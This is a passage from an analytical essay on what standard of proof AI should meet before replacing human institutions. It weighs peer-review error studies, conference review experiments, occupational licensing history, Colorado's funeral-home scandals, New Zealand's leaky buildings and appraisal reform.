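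Hartzog and Silbey discuss a proposal to prevent the damage by letting bureaucracies use AI only if specific people remain accountable and staff can verify that it works. They reply that people under pressure to save time or money will weaken these safeguards, and that vendors add to the pressure by offering their products cheaply until institutions depend on them. The imaginary editor who began rejecting low-scoring papers unread when submissions doubled behaved as they would predict.

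Taken literally, their argument goes further than a burden of proof. If even an accurate AI weakens the institution that uses it, better test results cannot help, and the AI can never be "proven". They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", yet the outright bans they suggest cover things like facial recognition surveillance and bulk sales of personal data. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed this gap between diagnosis and remedy in a podcast interview, *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, along with the case for AI tools built for a particular institution. *How Generative AI is destroying society*, an admiring post on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, notes that the critique is about current approaches and not every possible AI. On that reading, a different system could in principle meet the burden.

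Hartzog and Silbey also make the burden of proof easier to define, because naming what they expect AI to destroy shows what needs to be tested. For example, a journal could check whether young referees who have used AI for two years are worse at finding errors unaided than those who have not.

### Perlman's reply

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, responded to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, reprinted in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he writes that they never quite say what they are comparing AI with, but seem to have in mind courts, universities and newspapers as these ought to work. Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", but Perlman objects that they do not examine how serious those failings are, or when AI might reduce them.

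Perlman's best example concerns people who cannot afford a lawyer. *Robby The Robot vs. The Little Platoons* (Horwitz, 2026), a review of both papers, quotes his point that comparing imperfect AI help with no help is different from comparing it with a competent lawyer. It could therefore be right to allow the same legal AI for a tenant facing eviction alone but not for a company with lawyers on its staff. Perlman recommends "calibration" over "paralysis", which means weighing the drawbacks and benefits of each use of AI. He disclosed that the AI model Claude helped draft his text, and his school is enthusiastic about AI, but neither fact affects the logic of his argument.

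Perlman's comparison of an AI with no service at all is fair only while the people who have human help keep it, and the AI may affect how much human help is available. If a legislature cut legal aid on the ground that tenants now had software, some tenants would get the AI instead of a lawyer.

Horwitz finds the question of the baseline "somewhat beside the point". He values the paper because it treats institutions as social processes and not just as producers of outputs. He suggests reading Hartzog and Silbey as making a precautionary argument, in which the threat is so catastrophic and irreversible that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is the wrong method. In the formula, this makes H so large that the threshold is close to 1.

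This answers Perlman only if refusing AI would leave the institutions reasonably healthy, and Horwitz himself doubts that they are healthy now. He thinks commitment to institutions was collapsing well before AI, citing the *New York Times*, whose publisher gave in to a staff revolt against the opinion editor in 2020. He calls AI an accelerant on a house already on fire. If he is right, refusing a good AI could also do great harm wherever it would have helped an institution recover, and a large H alone would not settle the matter.

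### Would anyone switch back?

People tend to prefer whatever arrangement they already have. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease some quantity should explain why the present level is better than both. If they don't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence, which many people would not want enhanced or reduced. The test puts the burden of proof on whoever defends the present level.

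For AI review, the natural quantity is the share of papers that software alone judges. A journal where that share is already zero cannot lower it, so the test needs a different starting point. Imagine a conference that has used AI review for twenty years. Authors get a decision within a day, and the AI makes about as many errors as human referees would. A committee member now proposes replacing the AI with 28,000 volunteers, the size of AAAI's programme committee in 2026. Authors would wait months for a decision, and if each volunteer spent 15 hours on the job, the work would total 420,000 hours, mostly unpaid.

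The committee would probably refuse. Anyone who would vote with it, but who also opposes replacing human referees today, owes an explanation. The cost of switching could provide one. Let V be the advantage of human review over AI review, which could be negative. Let C be the cost of changing from human to AI review, and D the cost of changing back. Keeping human review today makes sense if V > −C, and keeping AI review at the imaginary conference makes sense if V < D. Opposing both changes is therefore consistent as long as

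−C < V < D.

Even so, anyone who opposes both changes has to accept that human review is worth less than what it would take to restore it. Someone who calls human judgement indispensable should be willing to give up a great deal to get it back. Hartzog and Silbey could reply that D would be enormous after twenty years, because hardly anyone would still know how to referee. They could then oppose switching back and still regard the original change as a disaster.

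The imaginary conference also gives the AI a twenty-year record, which no real AI reviewer has. A follower of Burke would defend both that AI and today's human referees because each has worked tolerably well for a long time. This position is consistent, but it favours whatever has a track record rather than human judgement as such. The test is more troubling for someone who says that people are better judges of papers but would not recruit them for the imaginary conference. The test cannot show that any current AI is adequate, because the example assumed the AI's error rate.

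## What peer review, licensing and audits can show for themselves

Burke's defence covers only institutions that have worked tolerably well, so somebody has to check that they have. *Keep calm and carry on* recounts that Drummond Rennie, deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, said that if peer review were a drug it "would never be allowed onto the market". Under the 1962 drug law, a lack of information counted against the applicant. Journals adopted peer review before anyone had put it through such a test, and legislatures required licences and audits without waiting for trials.

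One reply to the incumbents' defenders is that an institution that never had to prove its worth cannot fairly demand proof from its rival, so both should meet the same standard. This could mean that an AI may make as many errors as a referee but no more, or that nobody has to prove more about the AI than about the referee. An editor could consistently accept the same limit on errors for both and still require more evidence about the AI.

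### Is AI held to a double standard?

Philosophers have argued about this mainly in connection with transparency. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent people are. People can give reasons for their decisions, but often make them up afterwards without knowing it. A referee who dislikes a paper within a minute may spend the next hour finding a flaw in its methods, and then report only the flaw. Zerilli and colleagues would ask an AI for the kind of reasons that people give each other, not for an account of its inner workings. They criticise a British House of Lords committee that wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent AI in law, medicine and finance, even if it was less accurate. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research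 Young (2022) summarises for the British Psychological Society, similarly argue that people wrongly believe they understand how others decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* (2024), grants that AI may be as transparent as people. He argues that this is not enough, because what people cannot see in each other is fairly stable, uniform and safe, whereas AI systems differ in their data and goals and change quickly. His most dramatic example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would choose to do, but he also worries that an AI could discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. Journals have conflict-of-interest rules because editors know that referees may favour friends and obstruct rivals, but they have no such rule for a bias that editors don't know about.

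Hill's argument supports asking for more evidence about an AI, but not for fewer errors. It weakens as evidence accumulates, since he accepts that the difference might disappear if there were one kind of AI and it had proved predictable over a long period of observation. A vendor that replaces its model every few months loses part of that record each time.

If AI systems vary as much as Hill thinks, one system's misconduct is poor evidence about another. People seem to generalize anyway. In an experiment in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), an AI's immoral act changed people's moral view of AIs in general more than a human's immoral act changed their view of humans in general. People could therefore hold a chatbot scandal against a journal's AI reference checker without good reason.

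A different argument for asking more of AI is that engineers can inspect software and change it. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led its stability system to push the nose down. An account of what the system "believed" about the plane's angle would not have revealed that the design relied heavily on that one sensor. Engineers can correct such a design in every aircraft, which nobody can do with a habit of mind among pilots. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes a related case for holding AI to stricter standards of honesty than people, because AI systems cannot be personally liable for lying, as employees may be, and because monitoring an AI and automating the checks may cost much less. If trials of an AI are cheap, it is reasonable to require more of them.

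*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) treats the human standard as a minimum for AI that replaces or supports human decisions, such as a nurse's diagnosis of sepsis. *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) rejects that minimum when an AI is cheaper or faster. Suppose doctors detect 95% of cases of a deadly disease, but so late that treatment saves only 60% of those patients. An AI detects 90% of cases, early enough for treatment to save 80% of those patients. Of every 100 people with the disease, the doctors' diagnoses would save 57 and the AI's would save 72. The argument from cost is harder to apply, because the money saved has to do enough good elsewhere. Mainz and colleagues admit that many people would object if a hospital used a slightly worse cancer test to pay for better treatment of broken ankles.

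One standard compares the AI with the best human who is reasonably available, usually whoever would otherwise have made the decision. Even this lower standard requires knowing how well people do the job now.

### Peer review under test

*Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies* (2007) is a review of the evidence on peer review, published by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles evidence on medical treatments. Jefferson and colleagues searched up to June 2004 and found 28 comparative studies. Nine tested hiding the names of authors or referees, which had no clear effect. Two suggested that peer review makes papers more readable and better reported. Only one small study, in a specialist area, tested whether reviewers' judgements were valid. Jefferson and colleagues concluded that little evidence supported peer review as a guarantee of quality, but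 warned against taking this as evidence that it does not work.

Other researchers have measured how much referees miss. In a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, they sent 607 referees the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method inserted. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that the referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often caught biased randomisation, meaning patients had not been fairly allocated to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed it, but fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper did.

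Most journals use several referees. If each independently finds 29% of the major errors, three together will find 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%. The real figure is probably lower, because referees are likely to miss the same difficult errors. Training helps only slightly. In the one trial that counted errors, trained referees caught 3.25 out of nine and untrained ones 2.7, according to Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023). In an earlier study cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers did not notice that a fictitious paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

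Whether a paper deserves acceptance often has no right answer, unlike whether it contains a planted error. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice measured how much the acceptance decision depends on who makes it. In 2014 its programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, an experiment they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compares the results.

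| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The chance figure is how often the two committees would disagree if both accepted papers at random, at their actual acceptance rate. In 2021 that rate was 22.7%, so they would have split on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. If borderline papers count as agreements, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. But on 24 papers the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. They agreed even less about the best work. One committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the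 other picked 25, with only three in common.

Cortes and Lawrence also followed up on the 2014 papers seven years later. Among accepted papers, the referees' scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the rejected papers to publication elsewhere, and among these, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the process identified poor papers well but good papers badly. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and accepted papers mostly have similar scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the result fits the committees' disagreement about which papers were best.

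More agreement between referees would not necessarily be better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly but both be wrong. When referees disagree, one panel may accept an unusual paper that another rejects. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* treats this variety of views as a strength of human review, and objects that AI reviewers agree with each other too much.

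### Friedman, prices and midwives

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case against licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He chose medicine as his main example because the case for licensing is strongest there, and concluded that even physicians should not need a licence.

He doubted that licensing laws exist to protect the public, because in his experience the demand for them came from the occupation and hardly ever from customers it had cheated. Barbers care intensely about the rules of barbering, which their customers think about only when they need a haircut. He quoted an estimate that 75% of licensing boards were made up entirely of practitioners of the licensed occupation. The requirements could be absurd. Some states expected trainee barbers to complete a thousand hours of instruction, and Washington made vets swear that they were not communists before they could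 practice.

Friedman therefore wanted a general presumption against such restrictions, with the "burden of proof" on anyone who proposed an exception. This resembles Whately's presumption that every restriction is an evil, but Friedman gives a political reason for it. A legislature that considers each licence on its merits will hear mostly from the people who stand to gain, so it will overestimate the benefits, and a fixed burden of proof compensates for that. But the same reasoning applies to companies that sell AI, which are also a small group with a great deal at stake. Patients will be no better organised against them than customers were against the barbers.

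According to the health economist Uwe Reinhardt, quoted by Econlib, Friedman objected less to certification without a licensing requirement than to licensing, because certification alone lets patients decide whom to see.

Modern research partly supports Friedman on prices. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), Kleiner and colleagues found that stricter state limits on the work of nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3% to 16%, with no detectable change in infant deaths or the cost of malpractice insurance. Many other studies have found that people with licences earn more. Good evidence on quality is much scarcer, partly because so many specialists now treat each patient that it is hard to isolate the effect of licensing one of them.

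*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) avoids this difficulty by studying American midwives between 1900 and 1940. Most women then gave birth at home with one attendant, either a doctor or a midwife, and 22 states introduced midwife licences during the period. Because the states acted at different times, the paper could compare changes in maternal deaths where licensing began with changes elsewhere. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by about 7% to 8%, or about 50 deaths per 100,000 births, from a rate of roughly 700.

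States might have introduced licensing just as people were learning to keep wounds clean, which would also have reduced deaths. To test this, the researchers looked at deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth, which better hygiene should affect but midwife licensing should not. They found no sign that hygiene explained their result.

The campaign for these laws still looks much as Friedman would have predicted. Doctors blamed midwives for childbed fever, and some wanted to abolish midwifery, although studies at the time found that mothers attended by doctors died at higher rates than those attended by trained midwives. Many midwives were black or foreign-born and had little political influence. A self-interested campaign could evidently produce a law that saved lives, so the motives behind an institution are a poor guide to its effects.

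The midwife study measures the effect of moving from no regulation to some, and Anderson and colleagues warn that changing an existing system may have quite different effects. Kiser studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. There was little evidence that licensing affected the health of mothers or babies. The new licences gave mothers more choice, whereas the early ones had kept some midwives from practising. An AI that prescribes drugs would also enter a market full of licensed professionals, so we can infer little about its effects from Friedman's barbers or the midwives of 1910.

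### Who chooses the auditor

Financial audits have an unusually detailed record, because the PCAOB inspects a selection of them every year. In its 2024 inspections, it found that the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. An auditor can do too little work on accurate accounts, so these figures don't measure how many companies' accounts are wrong. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The inspections also don't measure how many companies keep honest accounts because they expect an audit.

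A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat offers better evidence about why audits fail. Large industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, these plants had randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more.

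Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the random assignment rather than the fee or the repeated measurements. It does show that lack of skill was not the old auditors' main problem. An AI that measured pollution perfectly could have much the same problem if each plant chose which AI to buy, because a vendor whose product failed too many plants would lose customers.

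### From a poor incumbent to a good AI

An AI's adequacy is relative to the incumbent, so learning that the incumbent is worse than expected makes the AI more likely to be adequate. Suppose a committee is considering an untested AI reviewer and thinks it equally likely to find any number of planted errors from zero to nine. If the committee believes that referees find six, four of the ten possible scores would make the AI adequate, so p is 0.4. The *BMJ* trial suggests that referees find about three, in which case seven of the ten scores would be adequate and p rises to 0.7.

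That is a large increase, but it would be the same for any untested AI, including a terrible one. The result is also still below both thresholds, 0.9 and 0.75, in the earlier example of two disagreeing committee members. To raise it further, the committee needs evidence about the AI itself. For example, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports a comparison in which AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts.

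A poor record could also lower the threshold. If referees catch few errors, a journal that replaces them with a bad AI loses less filtering. But this applies only to the job that someone has measured. The *BMJ* trial did not measure whether the prospect of review makes authors more careful, and a committee that cut H because of the trial would be assuming that it does not.

Evidence that an existing institution works badly should be treated differently from a lack of evidence about whether it works. The *BMJ* referees missed most of the errors, which lowers the standard a substitute has to meet. The Cochrane review of 2007 found hardly any studies of whether peer review works, so that standard remains unknown. A lack of evidence can also be misleading, as it was with the midwife laws, which states passed without a trial about a century before there was good evidence of their benefit. A legislature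 in 1910 that refused every unproven institution would have let more mothers die. Supporters of AI can use the same example, since an unproven AI may also be a good one.

Arguing that an institution should be replaced because it performs poorly also overlooks the possibility of repairing it. In Gujarat, the regulator got far more honest audits by changing who chose and paid the auditors. Chauvin and colleagues (2019) trained early-career researchers to check reports of medical trials with a purpose-built tool, and these trainees were more likely to detect inadequate reporting than the journals' usual reviewers. A fair comparison for an AI might therefore be the existing institution after a low-cost reform, provided someone will actually carry out that reform. If a journal has known for years that trained checkers would help and has never recruited any, the AI only has to be better than the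 journal's current review process.

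## Checks that were removed and then restored in stricter form

Trials like the *BMJ*'s measure how well a check works while it is in place. The harm it prevents may become visible only after somebody removes it. Legislatures have occasionally removed checks, and in four well-known cases a stricter one followed: medical licensing in the United States, funeral licensing in Colorado, building inspection in New Zealand and property appraisal in American lending. The losses in New Zealand and in American lending were enormous. Defenders of an incumbent can cite all four cases as warnings, though removal was not clearly the only cause of harm in any of them, and the appraisal case hardly involved a removal.

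### American medicine

In the early nineteenth century most American states licensed physicians, often through their medical societies. The penalties were light, and in some states an unlicensed healer lost only the right to sue patients for unpaid fees. Between the 1820s and the 1850s most of these states repealed the laws or stopped punishing people who broke them. Followers of Samuel Thomson, a New Hampshire farmer who sold a system of herbal medicine, had campaigned against the licences as a monopoly. Patients then had to rely on a doctor's reputation or diploma. A diploma proved little because many medical schools were businesses that depended on student fees.

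Nobody knows how much harm followed, because the country had no national death records. The licences had never guaranteed good treatment. Licensed physicians of the 1830s bled their patients and dosed them with calomel, a mercury compound, so a patient who went to one of Thomson's herbalists instead may have been no worse off.

States began to license physicians again in the 1870s. An 1882 West Virginia law required physicians to hold a diploma from a reputable medical college, pass an examination or have practised in the state for ten years. Frank Dent had practised for about six years, and the state board of health rejected his diploma from a college in Cincinnati. A court fined him $50. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the US Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that patients have to rely on a licence because few can judge a physician's learning themselves.

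The requirements became much stricter after 1910, when the Carnegie Foundation published Abraham Flexner's report on 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada. Flexner found many schools without proper laboratories or access to a hospital, and wanted most of them closed. State boards increasingly refused to license graduates of weak schools, and schools that could not afford to improve shut down, a trend that had begun before his report. Of the seven medical schools for Black students, only Howard and Meharry survived.

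Historians disagree about why the licences came back. Ronald Hamowy argued in 1979 that organised physicians wanted the laws to keep out competitors and raise their own incomes, which is close to Friedman's view. In a 2005 paper on the spread of licensing in eleven occupations, Marc Law and Sukkoo Kim concluded that the evidence better fitted the explanation that customers could no longer judge the quality of increasingly specialised work. The Cato Institute, introducing research on licensing laws for more than 250 occupations since 1870, says that relatively little is known about how licensing developed.

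Both explanations could be true. In 1840 a medical licence certified knowledge that was mostly useless. By 1900 physicians understood infection, so their training protected patients and gave them a better argument for excluding untrained rivals. The midwife licences of the following decades had the same mixture of selfish motives and real benefit. If licences were worth little when the states repealed them, their later return does not show that the repeal was a mistake.

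### Colorado's funeral homes

Colorado set up a board to examine embalmers in 1913, when people feared that badly embalmed bodies would spread smallpox. By 1977 smallpox was no longer a threat, and the state auditor recommended abolishing the board. The board had done little about prices or sales practices, its complaint records were too poor to evaluate, and it renewed licences without checking that holders were still competent. The legislature ended licensing in 1983, according to *Funeral Service Practitioners* (2007), a review by the Colorado Department of Regulatory Agencies, which oversees the state's licensed occupations.

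As Chesterton asks of reformers, the auditor had found out why the board existed and shown that the reason no longer applied. But by then the board had other duties, including one under a 1978 law to inspect every funeral home at least once every three years. That duty ended with the licence, leaving only a criminal code for funeral homes, federal rules on disclosing prices, and a voluntary certificate from an industry body, which about 18% of practitioners held in 2007.

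Restoring the licence was much harder than abolishing it. In Colorado, anyone who wants the state to regulate an occupation must first apply for a "sunrise review", in which the Department assesses whether unregulated practice "clearly harms or endangers" the public. This requirement essentially enacts Friedman's presumption against licensing. The Department advised against licensing funeral workers in 1990, 2002 and 2007, and concluded that the 2002 proposal had "failed to meet the statutory burden". In 2006 it also persuaded the governor to veto a bill for tougher standards, according to Colorado Politics (2023).

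The 2007 review shows how the burden of proof worked. The funeral directors' association submitted a file of complaints, and the Department accepted that five of them clearly illustrated harm. In the worst case, a funeral director faced more than 90 criminal counts, including stealing clients' money and failing to return ashes. She pleaded guilty to two charges and received six years in prison. The Department reasoned that the five cases involved alleged breaches of existing law rather than incompetence, so a licence would not have prevented them. It instead recommended a register of funeral directors, with powers to investigate complaints.

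The Department also admitted that complaints were hard to track without a licensing system to record them. It could not verify much of the association's file, and the courts had not replied when it asked how many cases they had handled. Fifteen states that licensed funeral directors answered its survey, reporting a total of 251 complaints about them in the latest year. Colorado had no comparable figure because, when it abolished the board, it stopped collecting the evidence that anyone would need to justify restoring it.

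Sunset Mesa, a funeral home in Montrose, was the first of the big scandals. Between 2010 and 2018, its director, Megan Hess, and her mother, Shirley Koch, promised families cremations but sold the bodies or parts of them, according to *Sunset Mesa Funeral Home Operators Sentenced to Federal Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado). Families often received somebody else's ashes. Hess's plea agreement lists at least 222 victims whose remains the pair stole and another 338 whose remains they "almost certainly" stole, according to Tabachnik's *Colorado funeral home owners resentenced to federal prison for selling body parts*. Courthouse News' *10th Circuit vacates 20-year sentence for woman who brokered body parts* gives a wider count of 811 bodies sold, with informed consent from only 42 families. Reuters journalists investigated the business before the FBI raided it in 2018. Hess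 was sentenced to 20 years in prison and Koch to 15. An appeals court vacated both sentences over errors in calculating the financial loss, but the judge imposed the same terms again in 2025, according to CPR News' *Sunset Mesa Funeral Home owners, convicted for selling body parts* (2025).

In October 2023, after someone reported a terrible smell, officials searched one of the Return to Nature funeral home's buildings, in Penrose. They found at least 190 decomposing bodies, some of which had been there since 2019. The owners, Jon and Carie Hallford, had taken more than $130,000 from families for burials and cremations that never happened, and had entered false details on death certificates, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Second Southern Colorado Funeral Home Operator Sentenced To 18 Years*. Jon Hallford was sentenced to 20 years in federal prison and Carie Hallford to 18. A state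 judge also gave Jon a concurrent 40-year sentence for abuse of a corpse (The Denver Gazette, 2026).

The funeral directors' association had applied for another review in June 2023, before anyone opened the Penrose building. In December the Department reversed its position and found it "clear that the public is harmed" by the lack of regulation, according to Denver7's *Our voices actually matter*. A state legislator who supported licensing said the recommendation made the path to licensing much easier.

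Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-173* (2024) requires funeral workers to have a licence from 1 January 2027. Applicants need a degree from an accredited mortuary school, a pass in a national examination, workplace experience and a fingerprint check, according to Bernard's *Laws Concerning Funeral Homes, Crematories, and Organ and Tissue Donations* (2025). The training requirements resemble those of 1978, but inspections are stricter because another 2024 law requires routine visits, which now take place at least once a year instead of once every three years. Experienced workers without a degree can get a provisional licence. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Funeral Workers Face Jan. 1 Licensing Deadline Under New Law* (2026) reports that about 1,100 people need a licence and that the state had approved 387 full and 333 provisional ones by early December 2026.

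A licence alone might not have prevented either scandal. Selling stolen remains was already illegal, and an embalming examination does not test honesty. Sam Delp, who runs the Department's licensing division, said even good regulation will not always stop people who intend to commit crimes. Licensing could have kept out some bad practitioners. The association had warned in 2007 that people in trouble in other states were moving to Colorado. But states that required licences also had thefts and felonies, according to the Department's survey.

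The loss of inspections probably mattered more. The Hallfords kept bodies for four years, so an inspection every three years would have come due at least once in that time. From 2022 the Department could inspect funeral homes unannounced, but it did not have to visit each one. When routine visits began in 2025, inspectors at a mortuary in Pueblo noticed a door behind a cardboard display and found 24 bodies. One of the owners told them that some had been there for about 15 years, according to Denver7's *Two new funeral home inspectors are a first for Colorado*. Police arrested the two owners in June 2026, as Gruver (2026) reports in *Brothers are accused of mishandling remains of two dozen people*. One of them had been the county coroner, so his public office evidently did not make inspections unnecessary.

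One of the 2024 reform laws closed inspection reports to the public, so families choosing a funeral home could not see what the new inspectors had found. The legislature reopened the reports in 2026, after reporters had noticed the closure (Franz and Woods, *Colorado restores access to funeral home inspection reports*, 2026).

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed rules about how to build with *performance-based* rules, which specify only what a building must achieve. It also let private certifiers compete with the councils that had previously inspected all building work (Regulatory Toolkit, *Regulating the Building Industry*). A builder could therefore choose who checked the work, much as a factory in Gujarat chose its auditor.

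Many houses of the following decade had plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame and little or no roof overhang. Rain got in through cracks and could not drain away. From 1995 a revised standard also allowed builders to use untreated pine for the frame, and it rotted. Some buildings became structurally unsound, and mould made others unhealthy. MBIE's *Weathertight homes*, a page from the ministry responsible for building, cites a 2009 estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for 42,000 affected buildings, or about NZ$270,000 each. In *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*, Easton gives a range that reaches NZ$33 billion, assuming 110,000 homes at NZ$300,000 each. Most of the difference comes from the number of houses, which is uncertain because owners may not discover the rot for years.

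The official inquiry of 2002, led by Don Hunn, a former head of the civil service, partly blamed the market. His Overview Group visited damaged buildings and interviewed architects, builders, council inspectors and private certifiers. According to the NZ Herald, Hunn concluded that building was "too complex an environment to place so much reliance on market forces", and that buyers had too little power against suppliers. But the inquiry's final section found the 1991 Act fundamentally sound, as Good Returns reported in *Building Act Sound* (2002). The people the group interviewed had no general wish to return to detailed rules about methods.

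Parliament replaced the Act in 2004. The new law ended private certification, required councils to gain accreditation before approving building work, and introduced licensing for building practitioners. Since 2012, only licensed practitioners have been allowed to carry out or supervise work that affects a home's structure or its resistance to water.

It is hard to say how much of the damage private certifiers caused, partly because New Zealand, unlike the regulator in Gujarat, changed the rules for everyone at once and left researchers with nothing to compare. Councils also approved leaky houses and later faced large claims for them, so keeping inspection public would not have been enough. The untreated timber and the fashion for flat roofs and plaster walls made mistakes far more expensive, and the government had also ended a training scheme for apprentice builders. The Act probably made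 a bad outcome more likely by relaxing the rules on methods while weakening the inspection that should have caught the failures.

New Zealand is now loosening its rules again. In 2025 the government announced plans to let plumbers and drainlayers certify their own work, and to stop making councils pay for other people's defects. It has since removed the need for consent to build a granny flat, the minister for building said in the New Zealand Government's *Speech* (2026). He also reported that inspectors had carried out 97.8% of about 87,000 inspections within three working days. That speed helps builders waiting on site, but the figure doesn't measure what inspectors missed. In July 2026 the National Party proposed letting engineers sign off some work without a council inspection, according to interest.co.nz's *National proposes changes to commercial building consents*.

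The Building Amendment Bill, which passed its first reading in July 2026, would change who pays when a building fails. Suppose a repair costs NZ$300,000, and a court finds the builder 80% responsible and the council 20%, but the builder has gone bankrupt. Under the existing rule, joint and several liability, the owner can recover the whole sum from the council. Under the bill's rule, proportionate liability, the council would owe only NZ$60,000, and the owner would lose the other NZ$240,000 unless insurance covered it. The bill would therefore require home warranties for most new homes and for major renovations costing NZ$100,000 or more, and professional insurance for designers and engineers, according to the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026).

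The minister calls this fairer, because councils have paid for defects they did not cause. It would also give councils less financial reason to inspect carefully. Insurers might take over some of the councils' role by refusing to cover careless builders, but they can also leave a market that becomes too expensive, as they did with private certifiers once the leaks became known. interest.co.nz's *A system that normalises failure* puts New Zealand's current building defect problem at NZ$2.5 billion, and asks whether self-certification will make it better or worse.

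### Property appraisal and the savings and loan crisis

Property appraisal fits the pattern least well, because before 1989 most American states had no appraiser's licence to remove. An appraiser estimates what a building is worth, so that a bank does not lend more against it than it could recover by selling it. In the early 1980s Congress instead relaxed the regulation of savings and loan associations, lenders that mostly financed homes. In 1982 it allowed them to put up to 40% of their assets into loans on commercial property, and removed the legal limit on how much they could lend relative to a property's value.

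That limit had protected against bad appraisals. Suppose an appraiser values a $1 million building at $1.2 million. A lender restricted to 80% of the appraised value can lend $960,000, which the building still covers. A lender with no limit can lend the full $1.2 million and is $200,000 short if the borrower defaults. Once the limit was gone, much more depended on appraisers, who needed no qualification and whose clients often wanted a high figure so the loan could go ahead.

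More than a thousand of these lenders failed between 1986 and 1995. Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut, writing for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 2000, put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. A House committee had reported in 1986 that faulty and fraudulent appraisals contributed to lenders' losses, but nobody can reliably say how much of the $153 billion they caused. Many of the lenders were in trouble before Congress changed the rules, because they had made long loans at low fixed rates and then had to pay savers much more when interest rates rose. Regulators also let insolvent lenders stay open, and property prices in Texas collapsed when oil prices did.

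The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 required federally regulated lenders to use state-licensed or state-certified appraisers for most larger property loans, and required those appraisers to follow written standards. This addressed incompetence, but lenders still chose the appraisers, who therefore still had a reason to be lenient. In the housing boom of the 2000s, lenders pressed licensed appraisers to reach the price a deal needed, and Congress banned that pressure in 2010. Regulators have since relaxed the appraiser requirement, and from 2019 they have exempted home loans of up to $400,000.

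### Licences that few people missed

Abolishing a licence usually attracts much less attention than this. Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*, searched forty years of state records and found only eight cases in which a state stopped licensing an occupation. Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors (in 1981 according to the article, but 1983 according to the state's own history). The other cases included watchmakers in Wisconsin and Minnesota, barbers in Alabama, and Colorado's private investigators and egg candlers, who hold eggs up to a light to check their condition.

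Wisconsin abolished its watchmakers' board in 1979, and Minnesota followed in 1983, when it had fewer than 100 watchmakers left. Colorado dropped its egg candlers' licence after reviewers pointed out in 1994 that candlers worked for wholesalers, who had their own reasons to sell good eggs. The state has not tried to restore that licence. Colorado stopped licensing private investigators in 1977, when its supreme court found the law too vague, and for more than thirty years anyone could do the job. The Department of Regulatory Agencies reviewed the question four times before 2011 and advised against restoring the licence each time.

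Alabama stopped licensing barbers in 1983, and for thirty years most of its counties required no barber's licence. The sponsor of the 2013 law that restored state licensing spoke of a duty to make the service safe and sanitary. Thornton and Timmons report no wave of infections or injuries that prompted the law.

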